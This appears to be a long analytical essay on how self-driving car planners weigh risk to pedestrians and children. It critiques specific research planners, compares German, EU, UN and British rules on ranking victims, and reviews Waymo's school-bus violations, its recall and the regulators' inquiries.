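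The responsibility term fits badly with care for children. The nine-year-old in Santa Monica crossed away from the crosswalk, so a planner that treated this as a violation would have discounted part of the risk to her. The discount would not deter her either, because young children don't know how the planner weighs risk and often act on impulse. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that responsibility is hard to judge, and that a careless pedestrian differs from one who runs into the road to escape a pursuer. But their planner makes no exception for children. The equality and worst-off terms still count the risk to a child in full, which limits the damage. Their paper leaves the size of the discount open.

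The formula as the preprint gives it also has a problem, because J_B is an average while J_R is a plain sum. With three people in the scene, J_B adds w_B/3 times each person's risk to the cost, and the responsibility term J_R subtracts w_B × r times that risk. If r is above one third, the subtraction is larger, and the two terms together reward the planner for putting that person in more danger. The researchers say they used the same weight in both terms to prevent this. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would prevent it, because each person's risk would then add to the cost for any r below 1.

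### Three people, two options

These terms can conflict in the same situation. For example, a car might have a pedestrian ahead, a passenger inside and another driver following close behind. The car can keep its speed or brake hard.

| Option | Risk to pedestrian | Risk to passenger | Risk to following driver | Total risk | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
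| Brake hard | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.004 |

Keeping speed has the lower total risk, but braking has the smaller average gap between two people's risks, so its equality term is lower. If the designers give J_B and J_E the same weight and ignore the other terms, the cost is 0.0123 for keeping speed and 0.0100 for braking, and the car brakes. The car would keep its speed only if they gave total risk more than 2.4 times the weight of equality.

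A social weight on the pedestrian can also change the result. If a planner that considers only total risk multiplies the risk to the pedestrian by w, the total weighted risk is 0.012w + 0.001 for keeping speed and 0.002w + 0.016 for braking. The total for braking is lower when w is above 1.5, so the car brakes.

A risk limit can rule out an option before the planner applies any weights. If no one may face a risk above 0.01, keeping speed is invalid because the pedestrian's risk is 0.012, so the planner does not compare that option with braking. If the limit is 0.015, both options are valid and the planner uses the weights to choose between them.

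The worst-off term uses the harm H alone, regardless of how likely it is. Suppose the pedestrian's H is 0.6 if the car hits her at full speed and 0.4 if it brakes first, while the other two people would suffer at most 0.1. With the exponent γ = 1, the term is 0.6 for keeping speed and 0.4 for braking. That difference is 50 times the difference in the equality term, so the worst-off term would decide nearly every case. With γ = 10, the values shrink to 0.0060 and 0.0001, which are similar in size to the other terms. The exponent therefore controls how much the planner will give up to avoid a severe injury that is unlikely to happen.

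A third option might give all three people a risk of 0.008. This would quadruple the pedestrian's risk compared with hard braking and help nobody. The total-risk term would rise from 0.006 to 0.008, but the equality term would fall from 0.004 to zero. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 0.008 for the new option and 0.010 for hard braking, so the planner would choose the new option. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many of them regard it as a serious objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The worst-off term might protect the pedestrian, depending on how hard the car would hit her. It would be more reliable to discard every path that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody before adding up the terms.

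*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar criticism of the Munich planner. A published commentary objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Some conflict is inevitable in any formula with several aims. It is harmful when the designers have not noticed it, because the formula's weights then settle a moral question without anyone intending them to.

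### Testing the Munich planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners. Some are recordings of real traffic, and others are dangerous situations that researchers built by hand. The scenarios cover cities, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China.

The researchers compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The public code, TUMFTM's *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), has a separate file of weights for each version, so an engineer can switch the software from ethical to selfish by loading a different file.

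Because most of the risks were close to zero under every planner, the researchers looked at the 100 highest risk values for each group of road users. The two planners that considered risk produced lower risks for everyone than the standard planner did. The ethical planner shifted some risk from vulnerable road users to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. Vulnerable users still faced higher risks than the people in the car, since a collision hurts them more.

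The simulated accidents gave weaker support. Total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, even though the ethical planner had lowered their estimated risks. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the best evidence for the planner is still a reduction in estimated risk, which the planner itself calculates and is designed to minimise. If its forecasts or its harm formula are wrong, it can lower the estimated risk without making anyone much safer.

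The test also could not show whether people would behave more responsibly around the car, because the simulated road users followed fixed tracks and did not react to it. In the example above, a real driver behind the car would often brake as well.

For the test, the researchers gave all the principles equal weights as an example. They did not recommend weights for real traffic or a value for the maximum acceptable risk. These choices matter because a planner can reduce total harm and still leave pedestrians worse off. A later paper, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), also used CommonRoad and reports less total harm than the method it started from, but says that its weighting might lead to more harm for vulnerable road users.

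In February 2023, TUM (2023) announced plans to test the Munich planner on the street in a research vehicle called EDGAR. Until then, the planner had run only in simulations. The published code may be too slow for street use. According to its instructions, running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours in ten parallel processes with a graphics processor, or roughly 14 minutes of processing per scenario.

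### Weighting people by category

The Munich planner has no explicit weight for pedestrians. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add one in *Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding*. Their planner first estimates a risk value for each road user. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where some of the team work, this estimate accounts for speed, distance and how predictably the person behaves. The planner then weights each value by the category of road user, which the researchers call social concern.

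The planner combines the weighted values into what Lu and colleagues call a "behavioural belief", which guides the car's decision. HKUST describes this step as predicting how the car's action would affect the traffic as a whole, for example whether a quick lane change would make nearby drivers brake suddenly. This belief is a numerical summary of the situation, not a conviction that pedestrians are important. Their importance enters the calculation earlier, through the weights.

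The Munich planner already puts everyone's risk into one formula, though it handled people's reactions to the car and to each other poorly. HKUST presents the combined view as the main advance because existing self-driving cars, it says, can only assess risks in pairs, which is too sweeping as a description of earlier research. A planner that predicted people's reactions could account for the fact that stopping for a pedestrian in one lane, for instance, may lead a driver in the next lane to pull out and pass, endangering the pedestrian again.

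Lu and colleagues also tested their planner in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios. Their abstract, which MindBlog's *Socially sensitive autonomous vehicles* (2025) reprints, gives two sets of results:

| Measure | All road users | Vulnerable road users | The car itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 26.3% lower | 22.9% lower | – |
| Protection in accidents | 17.6% better | 51.7% better | 8.3% better |

Risk is an estimate of what might happen, including in the many encounters that end safely. Protection in accidents concerns the collisions that happened in the simulation. The two rows cannot be added or averaged, and a planner could do well on one and badly on the other. HKUST's announcement mixes the two measures, describing the 51.7% as a cut in "potential harm" to pedestrians and cyclists and the 8.3% as a reduction in the car's "risk levels", though the abstract reports both as protection in accidents.

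Surprisingly, a planner designed to favour vulnerable road users lowered their risk by a smaller percentage than it lowered risk overall. This does not mean that the weights failed, because encounters between vehicles may have been easier to make safer. The 51.7% looks much more like the effect of a deliberate priority, but its reliability depends on how many simulated collisions it is based on. In the Munich test, accidents were rare enough for the harm figures to conflict with the risk figures.

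Both rows give results for the whole scheme, including its risk estimates and combined view of the traffic, so neither isolates the effect of the social weights. The most direct check would be to rerun the same planner with every weight set to 1. If vulnerable road users did nearly as well, most of the benefit would have come from better prediction.

According to HKUST, cars with the new planner also finished their driving tasks 13.9% faster on average. This suggests that protecting pedestrians need not slow traffic down. It also suggests that the old planner was far from the best available compromise between safety and speed, so a new design could improve both. Once designers have used up such easy gains, they will have to choose between the two more often.

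Hai Yang, the professor who led the work, says the system emulates the human capacity for "moral reasoning". HKUST's clearest example is a car that yields to a pedestrian even though the rules would let it proceed. This behaviour protects the pedestrian, and the social weight behind it encodes a priority, but the people who chose the weight did the moral reasoning.

### Risk as other people face it

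Tolksdorf and colleagues think that planners consider risk too narrowly. A self-driving car that overtakes another vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead may have correctly calculated that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know what the car is about to do and may react badly. The risks differ between the two vehicles because the car and the other driver have different information, and because a collision would injure the occupants of each vehicle differently.

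The Munich planner uses only the car's own uncertainty about other people, so Tolksdorf and colleagues are right that it ignores the difference in knowledge. Their claim that it also ignores the difference in injury goes too far, because its harm formula accounts for the masses of both parties and treats people inside and outside vehicles separately. It therefore gives a child pedestrian and a passenger very different harm values in the same collision.

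For each other road user, the 2026 planner calculates one risk from the car's viewpoint and another from that person's viewpoint. For the second, it assumes that the person roughly expects the car's planned path, and estimates how uncertain they are about it. It then minimises one of three costs, together with a penalty for straying from the intended route and speed. The egoistic cost includes only the risks from the car's viewpoint, the altruistic cost includes only those from other people's viewpoints, and the collective cost is the average of the two.

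The researchers ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 involving merging and 65 from recordings of an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other costs, at low, moderate and high uncertainty. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective cars waited for it to pass. In one merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap behind them.

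The collective planner exposed the car to between 7.5% and 8.7% more risk than the egoistic planner did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by between 8.4% and 22.3%. The average distance the car travelled changed little, from about 1% less to about 2% more, depending on the type of road and the uncertainty. The altruistic planner, which ignored the risk to the car's own passengers, had the worst overall result. It put the car in considerable danger without protecting others consistently better than the collective planner did.

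These results show that the viewpoint affects the planner's choices, but they are weak evidence about pedestrians. The scenarios were turns, merges and highway driving, and the examples in the paper involve other vehicles. The other road users did not react to the car. The researchers also set the uncertainty in other people's expectations of the car by hand, because models of those expectations are at an early stage. They multiplied the spread of the predictions by one factor for everyone in a scene. A single factor leaves out differences between people, such as between a driver who can see the car coming and a child behind a van who may not know it is there.

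Tolksdorf and colleagues call the car's estimate of its own predictability "a form of self-reflection". That overstates it, since the estimate was only a scaling factor in this experiment, and whether such a calculation has anything to do with empathy is a separate question. The idea is still useful in the case of the child by the van. Careful drivers consider whether a child has seen them as well as whether they can stop. A planner that could reliably estimate whether the child has seen the car would slow down more for one who is facing away, even at the same distance and with the same forecast of her path. It would be responding to one of the reasons for taking care, which a planner that only gives children a fixed weight does not do.

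### Who chooses the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights and the risk limit. They also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose differently, and they planned to ask people for their preferences in user studies. These proposals are in tension. The researchers point out that passengers have a reason to prefer cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, which gives manufacturers a reason to sell such cars. If each owner sets the weights, the pedestrian who bears the risk has no say, and young children would have no direct say under any of these arrangements.

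Local custom is another possible guide. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts told interviewers that cars should behave in ways that other road users recognise as fair and courteous. Ideas of courtesy vary from place to place, and the study mentions the different norms among cyclists in the Netherlands and the United States. A car that follows local custom is easier to predict, which makes it safer. But custom can be unjust, as the Portland drivers' treatment of black pedestrians was.

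Yang says adjustable weights are an advantage because some countries put the protection of vulnerable road users first while others care more about traffic flow, and new weights would let the cars "drive like locals". In the invented example, suppose braking hard delays the car by three seconds and the planner gives the pedestrian a social weight of 2. Before counting the delay, the planner scores keeping speed at 0.025 and braking at 0.020, and it chooses the lower score. With a penalty of 0.001 per second of delay, braking scores 0.023 and the car brakes. If a city that prefers traffic flow raises the penalty to 0.002, braking scores 0.026 and the car keeps its speed.

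The pedestrian's social weight is 2 in both cases. A regulator who required only that weight would not guarantee her any particular level of protection, because a higher penalty for delay can cancel its effect. With a penalty of 0.005 per second, the car would brake only if her weight were above 3.

In the Munich planner, the number of people nearby also affects this balance. J_B divides the total risk by the number of road users, so that the same weights can work in quiet and busy scenes. This changes how risk compares with delay, though not which of two paths has the lower total risk. In a scene with three people, a risk of 0.012 to one pedestrian adds 0.004 to the average. In a scene with twenty, it adds only 0.0006, while a second of delay counts as much as before. The presence of distant drivers who are in no danger can therefore make the car less likely to slow down for a child.

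A maximum acceptable risk avoids both problems because the planner applies the limit before considering time, and including distant drivers in the calculation does not weaken it. A city that wanted faster traffic would have to raise the limit openly, and people could argue about the new figure. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, a 2023 follow-up to the Munich planner, proposes weighing the risks of self-driving cars against their benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a patient who risks the side effects of a medicine also gets the benefit, while a pedestrian can be injured by a car that is saving time for someone else.

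### The reasons behind a number

A company could give pedestrians a social weight of 1.5 for several reasons. Pedestrians have no car body to protect them. They also pose very little danger to others, so it may be unfair to make them bear much of the risk. Or the company might fear lawsuits and bad publicity. The planner makes the same choices whatever the reason, and nobody could work out the reason from the number.

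A good harm formula already accounts for how easily pedestrians are hurt, so multiplying their risk by an extra weight for that reason would count their fragility twice. This makes fragility one of the weakest justifications for the weight, though it is the most obvious. Designers who want an extra weight need another argument, such as fairness to people who do not endanger others.

The reasons for a weight can support different numbers for a new kind of road user. Suppose the original list covers pedestrians and cyclists, and engineers must add motorcyclists. Motorcyclists are fragile, which supports giving them the same weight as cyclists. But they also ride heavy, fast machines that can kill a pedestrian, so a weight based on fairness to people who pose little danger should be lower for them. An engineer who knows why pedestrians have a weight of 1.5 can work out roughly where motorcyclists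 belong. The planner has only the number, so it will use whatever weight the engineer enters and cannot detect a mistake in it.

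## Laws that require care for vulnerable people and forbid ranking victims

When a driverless car cannot avoid endangering someone's life, German and European Union law forbids it to favour one person over another because of personal characteristics. The same laws require cars to take care around pedestrians and cyclists, and in Germany around children and older people in particular. A designer who must obey both rules may wonder whether the car can ever give a child more weight than an adult.

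### German and EU rules

An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. The commission prohibited any distinction between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. It also prohibited trading off one victim against another, although it thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justified. It added that people who create the risk must not sacrifice those who had no part in it.

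One reason to forbid ranking victims is human dignity. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) explains in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?") that under this principle, no one may be treated as an object or an interchangeable quantity, and all people have equal worth. If the state allowed algorithms to decide who lives, it could seem to approve of the idea that some lives are worth less. This is a practical concern because many people say in surveys that a car should spare the young.

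Germany added rules for driverless cars to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The current text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires such a car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life first, so the car should hit a fence rather than a person. If every option endangers someone's life, the system may not weigh people further by personal characteristics. This clause is narrower than the commission's rule. It does not mention the number of people, so its wording leaves open whether a car may steer towards one person to spare five.

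The act also requires the car to obey the traffic rules for drivers. One of these requires drivers to ensure they pose no danger to children, older people and people who need help, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake. A car that never took age into account could not obey this rule.

The EU rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving a model of fully automated vehicle. It covers vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Its requirements depend on the situation:

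| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | The car shall anticipate danger involving vulnerable road users, including those hidden from view |
| Emergency | The car should take account of the vulnerability of the people involved |
| Emergency | The car shall not put the lives of people outside it second to the lives of people inside |
| Unavoidable risk to one life or another | The car shall not weight people by personal characteristics |

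Only the requirement on vulnerability in an emergency uses "should" instead of "shall". A manufacturer who thought it conflicted with the ban would therefore have good reason to put the ban first.

The duty to care for vulnerable people and the ban on ranking victims overlap because vulnerability has different sources. A pedestrian is vulnerable because she has no car around her, which changes when she gets into one, whereas a child's small size and an old man's brittle bones are personal characteristics. The German and EU clauses don't list the characteristics they cover, but the ethics commission's list would include both of these.

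In 2020, an independent expert group on the ethics of automated vehicles advised the European Commission to concentrate on vulnerability that comes from how people travel. It recommended that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists if that is necessary to give them the same protection as other road users. Anyone can enter or leave these categories, so the advice fits more easily with a ban on weighting people by age or disability.

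### Slowing for children and steering towards an adult

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a school at 25 mph. Children are getting out of parked cars on the right, and an adult is walking along the left edge of the road. The car slows to 15 mph because of the children. Slowing down for them is lawful, and the German driving rule may require it.

Suppose a child runs out and the car cannot stop in time. If it brakes in a straight line, the risk to the child is 0.30. If it also steers left, the risk to the adult is 0.40. A planner that weighs the two risks equally keeps the car straight. If the designers have given children a social weight of 1.5, the child's risk counts as 0.45, so the car steers towards the adult. The weight has put him in danger because he is not a child, which the German and EU clauses forbid.

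Slowing down is different because it doesn't endanger anyone to protect the child. The lower speed also protects the adult, and its main drawback is a delay of a few seconds for the passengers.

Outside the school, age helps the car predict what people will do, since a child is more likely than an adult to run into the road. An adult swaying at the kerb would justify the same caution. Once the child is in front of the car and the adult is to the left, the car no longer needs the child's age to predict where she will be, so giving weight to age would only rank one life above the other.

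A planner might still use age to estimate how badly each person would be hurt. Because older people are more fragile, a car that minimised expected deaths would tend to steer towards the younger person. The choice would be based on medical risk, not the worth of either life, but the car would still be using age to select whom to endanger. The clauses contain no exception for medical reasons, so a manufacturer is safer leaving age out of the harm formula, as the Munich planner does.

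The example also shows that if a car uses one social weight for everything, the weight that slows it near a school could make it steer towards an adult a few seconds later. Designers could switch the weight off in emergencies, but they would have to define exactly when an emergency begins, and the car's behaviour might change abruptly at that point. It would be simpler to count every life equally and rely on the car's forecasts to make it careful. If the prediction program gives children a higher probability of running into the road, the planner will slow the car near them without a social weight.

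### When ordinary driving shifts risk

Precaution can also move risk from one person to another. If a company routes its cars away from schools at drop-off time, people on other streets get the extra traffic. A car that moves away from children on one side of the road gets closer to a cyclist on the other.

The following invented figures show how many people a fleet would hit in ten million passes along such a street, depending on where its cars drive in the lane. We assume that every collision is equally harmful.

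| Position | Children hit | Adult cyclists hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Half a metre to the left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One metre to the left | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Moving half a metre to the left gives the lowest total. This puts the cyclists at more risk, but it can be justified without valuing a child above an adult. A planner would move a full metre only if it gave each child more than three times the weight of a cyclist, accepting three more collisions with cyclists to prevent one with a child. Those cyclists couldn't be identified in advance, but over ten million passes the result resembles steering towards an adult to avoid a child.

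The German and EU clauses probably do not cover this choice, because they apply only when danger to life is unavoidable, and here the car could slow down or wait. A manufacturer could therefore build into everyday driving a preference that it is forbidden to use in an unavoidable crash. The EU expert group of 2020 drew a less sharp line between the two situations. It thought that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash could be ethically sound if it followed from the way the car always distributes risk. This is closer to how planning software works, since it compares probabilities in both situations. However, this approach makes the everyday distribution of risk much more important, and a ban limited to unavoidable danger does not regulate that distribution.

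A better rule for ordinary driving might let a car use age to predict behaviour, but forbid it from using age as a reason to add more risk for some people than it removes for others. Under that rule, the car in the example could move half a metre but not a full metre.

### The UN regulation and Britain's draft principles

UN News and others reported the adoption of UN rules on automated driving in June 2026, but the rules are not yet in force. Countries voted on identical rules under two separate agreements on June 24, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under a 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it and voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such provision.

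The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, to the members of the 1958 agreement on July 30, 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object within six months. That is unlikely after a unanimous vote. The regulation will enter into force on the day of its adoption, probably at the end of January 2027. In September, GRVA, the UN working party responsible for the rules, was still revising the guidance on how to interpret them.

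Britain is preparing its own test under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft safety principles. The consultation on them closed on September 9. The transport secretary must have particular regard to the final principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report every year on how well the fleet meets them. The law firm CMS expects the act to be fully in effect in the second half of 2027.

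The draft requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, but some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low for machines that never get drunk, tired or distracted.

None of the ten principles bans weighting people by personal characteristics. Under Principle 6, vehicles should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Unlike the German and EU clauses, this principle covers everyday driving, so it could apply to a fleet that passes too close to cyclists. It could also apply to a car that detects children later than adults, even though nobody programmed a preference.

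The EU regulation is weaker on this point. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a comparable human-driven vehicle poses. A fleet that made passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe could lower the overall risk. Principle 6 would at least require someone to ask whether the cyclists' loss was disproportionate, though the draft does not define "disproportionate". The government's explanation is stricter and says that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group. A small increase in risk to cyclists might therefore satisfy the principle but would not meet the standard in the explanation.

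Under principle 7, vehicles should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. This includes "being considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, object that "considerate" appears weaker than the careful and competent standard. Their firm asked for stronger wording and for explicit recognition of vulnerable road users as a group, including riders of micromobility vehicles. It also wanted principle 6 to say that cars should take active steps to minimise risk, instead of only "seeking to" minimise it, as in the draft.

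The objection to "considerate" is partly right, because the word already has a modest meaning in British traffic law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver lacks reasonable consideration for other people only if the driving inconveniences them, for example by splashing pedestrians. Someone who read principle 7 in that sense might think a car was considerate as long as it did not inconvenience anybody. But the word should not lower the minimum standard, because it appears as an example under a duty to interact safely, and the careful and competent standard applies anyway.

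The wording of principle 7 also resembles Britain's Highway Code, which puts the road users most at risk in a collision at the top of a hierarchy. The code gives those who can do the most harm the greatest responsibility to reduce danger. It ranks people by how much care others owe them, and a driver can follow it without deciding whom to hit.

### Building on a driver's duty of care

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and his collaborators at Ford propose a way to handle emergencies without comparing victims. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that traffic laws and court decisions already contain a social contract for driving. Under this contract, drivers owe other road users a duty of care, which means obeying traffic laws unless they must break one to avoid a collision.

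If a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid him, as long as nobody is coming the other way. It may not swerve into an oncoming car whose driver has done nothing wrong. If it cannot avoid the cyclist without endangering someone else, it should brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane, even if hitting the other car would probably cause less harm. The car still owes a duty of care to the person who caused the conflict, but it may not protect that person by endangering others.

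Gerdes also doubts that a car could reliably compare the injuries in the time available, because it does not know how everyone will react or what each impact will do. His approach avoids that calculation and fits the German and EU bans, since having caused a conflict, unlike age or sex, is not a personal characteristic. It also avoids a fault of the Munich planner, which discounts the risk to people who break the rules. Under Gerdes' proposal, the car must still do all it can to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in the wrong place.

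The argument that the person hit broke a social contract works less well for children. Gerdes says that people who follow the rules will have nothing to fear from such cars, but a four-year-old cannot be expected to know the rules. If she runs out and the car can avoid her only by swerving towards an adult, it must stay in its lane, so she bears the consequences of a mistake for which hardly anyone would blame her. This may still be the right result, because the adult did nothing wrong either.

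Some conflicts have no human cause. Gerdes mentions that mechanical failures, falling trees and sinkholes can also cause collisions. If a car's brakes fail and it can avoid only one of two pedestrians, neither of them created the conflict, so his principle of resolving a conflict with the person who created it gives no basis for choosing between them. A fault in the car itself may suggest that the people inside should bear more of the risk, but Gerdes does not say so.

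The proposal also needs a threshold for how much risk the car may impose on someone else. Moving slightly left to miss a cyclist, for example, might create a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting an oncoming car. The car could hardly swerve at all if the law forbade any added risk. Allowing some would require designers to compare risks again, though they would be limiting the danger to bystanders rather than ranking the bystanders themselves.

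Gerdes thinks engineers can turn the duty of care into a few simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a "reasonable and prudent speed". Following distance is fairly easy to calculate, but the duty of care does not specify what speed is prudent. Investigators are still examining whether 17 mph was prudent outside the school in Santa Monica.

### Measuring consideration

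An examiner can observe how a car drives but not its attitude. Britain's driving test and vehicle approval agencies have adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, which would be compared with a driver good enough to start training as an examiner. These methods rely on trained judgement, which can cover many situations, but examiners may disagree about what is considerate, and manufacturers need to know before the test what will pass.

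A regulator could make the word more precise by choosing a situation, something to measure and a limit. The Highway Code already does this for cyclists, with a minimum gap of 1.5 metres for drivers overtaking them at up to 30 mph. For children, a rule might say that a car passing parked vehicles outside a school at drop-off time must be able to stop within 6 metres. With the half-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier, the car could go no faster than about 14 mph. A limit of 4 metres would reduce this to just under 11 mph. Choosing between 4 and 6 metres is still a value judgement, but people could see it and debate it.

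Consideration also includes not frightening people. If an older woman is crossing slowly, an examiner could record where the car stops and whether it creeps forward before she reaches the other side. If pedestrians often hurry or step back in front of a car, the car is probably pressuring them, even if it never comes close to hitting anyone.

Engineers could test whether a car follows principle 6 by comparing how early it brakes for a child-sized dummy and an adult-sized one. To test whether it complies with the German and EU bans, they could stage the same emergency twice with both dummies, swapping their positions the second time. If the car steers away from the child both times, it is probably using age or size to choose. Passing a few such tests would not prove that it never does, since age or size might affect its choice only in close cases.

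Injury figures are less useful at the approval stage. The British government considered and rejected a target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. No self-driving fleet operates at scale in Britain, so there would be too little data, and the results would arrive after the decision to authorise the vehicle. These are good reasons not to use a target for approval, but annual reports could still include injury rates for each group. The consultation quotes Waymo's claims of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers and 82% fewer with cyclists. Principle 6 needs this kind of breakdown, ideally with separate figures for children and older people.

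When the EU's regulation was still a draft, ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, complained that the proposed tests mostly covered how a car deals with other vehicles and did not adequately cover pedestrians and cyclists in cities. The EU amended the annex on assessment in March 2026. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has published guidance on how manufacturers can provide evidence for each requirement.

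Manufacturers can also optimise their cars for precise tests. A company could pass by limiting its cars to 14 mph outside every school on its map, without slowing them in other places where children get out of parked cars. Examiners can make this harder by keeping some scenarios secret and varying where, when and why children are present. The British government left explainability out of its principles because it prefers to address the subject elsewhere, so a car could pass without giving reasons for its speed.

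## Stopped school buses and the purpose of a rule

US traffic law gives children priority around stopped school buses and leaves drivers no discretion. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on the driver's side) extended, other drivers must stop. All 50 states have this rule, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In Texas, a driver who stops but then moves off while the signals are still on also breaks the law.

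The rule exists because children may cross the road in front of the bus, which hides them from other drivers. Even a driver who looks carefully and sees nobody could miss a small child standing just past the front corner of the bus. If the child stepped out, a passing car might not stop in time, even at 10 mph. Drivers therefore have to wait whether or not they can see a child, whereas at a stop sign at a junction they may go once they have checked that the road is clear.

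### What the car must recognise and remember

To obey the rule, a car has to tell a school bus from a city bus and an active signal from an inactive one. A flashing light is dark in some camera images, so the software has to combine images taken over a short period. A car coming from the bus's right may not be able to see the stop arm. The car also has to recognize the road layout, because drivers in Texas don't have to stop for a bus on a separate roadway.

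Once the car has stopped, its software also needs a record of what it is waiting for. If a lorry blocks the view of the lights, the signals may still be on. A child who has walked behind the bus is still there, although no sensor can detect her. The car should move only when it has evidence that the signals are off, not just because it can no longer detect them.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

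NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, then steered round the front of the bus and drove back along the bus's whole left side, past the stop arm. On the way it passed close to students who were getting off, and passed the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children from walking where the bus driver can't see them.

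A local television station broadcast video of the event, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17. The agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had occurred, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Atlanta's schools later reported six cases since May, the latest on November 11, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district in Texas, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 since August.

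The Straits Times reports that in one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In a letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the district's lawyer described what seems to be the same event, writing that the student had just walked in front of the Waymo and was still in the road when it passed the bus. The car's path may have been clear by then, which would be enough reason to go at a stop sign but not at a stopped school bus.

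Waymo had already changed the software by the time the letter became public. Its engineers identified a fault in October, and the company updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. On December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, none of which needed a workshop visit. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

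The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused. Halting the service during those hours would have protected the children without relying on software to recognise a bus, but passengers would have lost their rides. Waymo's managers were making the same kind of trade-off as a planner that compares a child's risk with a passenger's time, but for the whole fleet.

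### Violations after the fix

Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin. In early December, the school district lent the company seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a recording from December 19 in which a Waymo slows but does not fully stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it.

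By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations. Nineteen came in the three months before its November 20 letter, and five came in the next eight weeks or so, which included the winter holiday. The weekly rate had fallen, but with so few violations the drop could be chance, and the number of Waymo cars in the city may have changed.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the NTSB opened its own inquiry on January 23, the day of the Santa Monica collision. The agency's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), focuses on an incident in Austin on January 12. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"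 The agent answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four human drivers had passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and another followed the Waymo past it.

The NTSB has not determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

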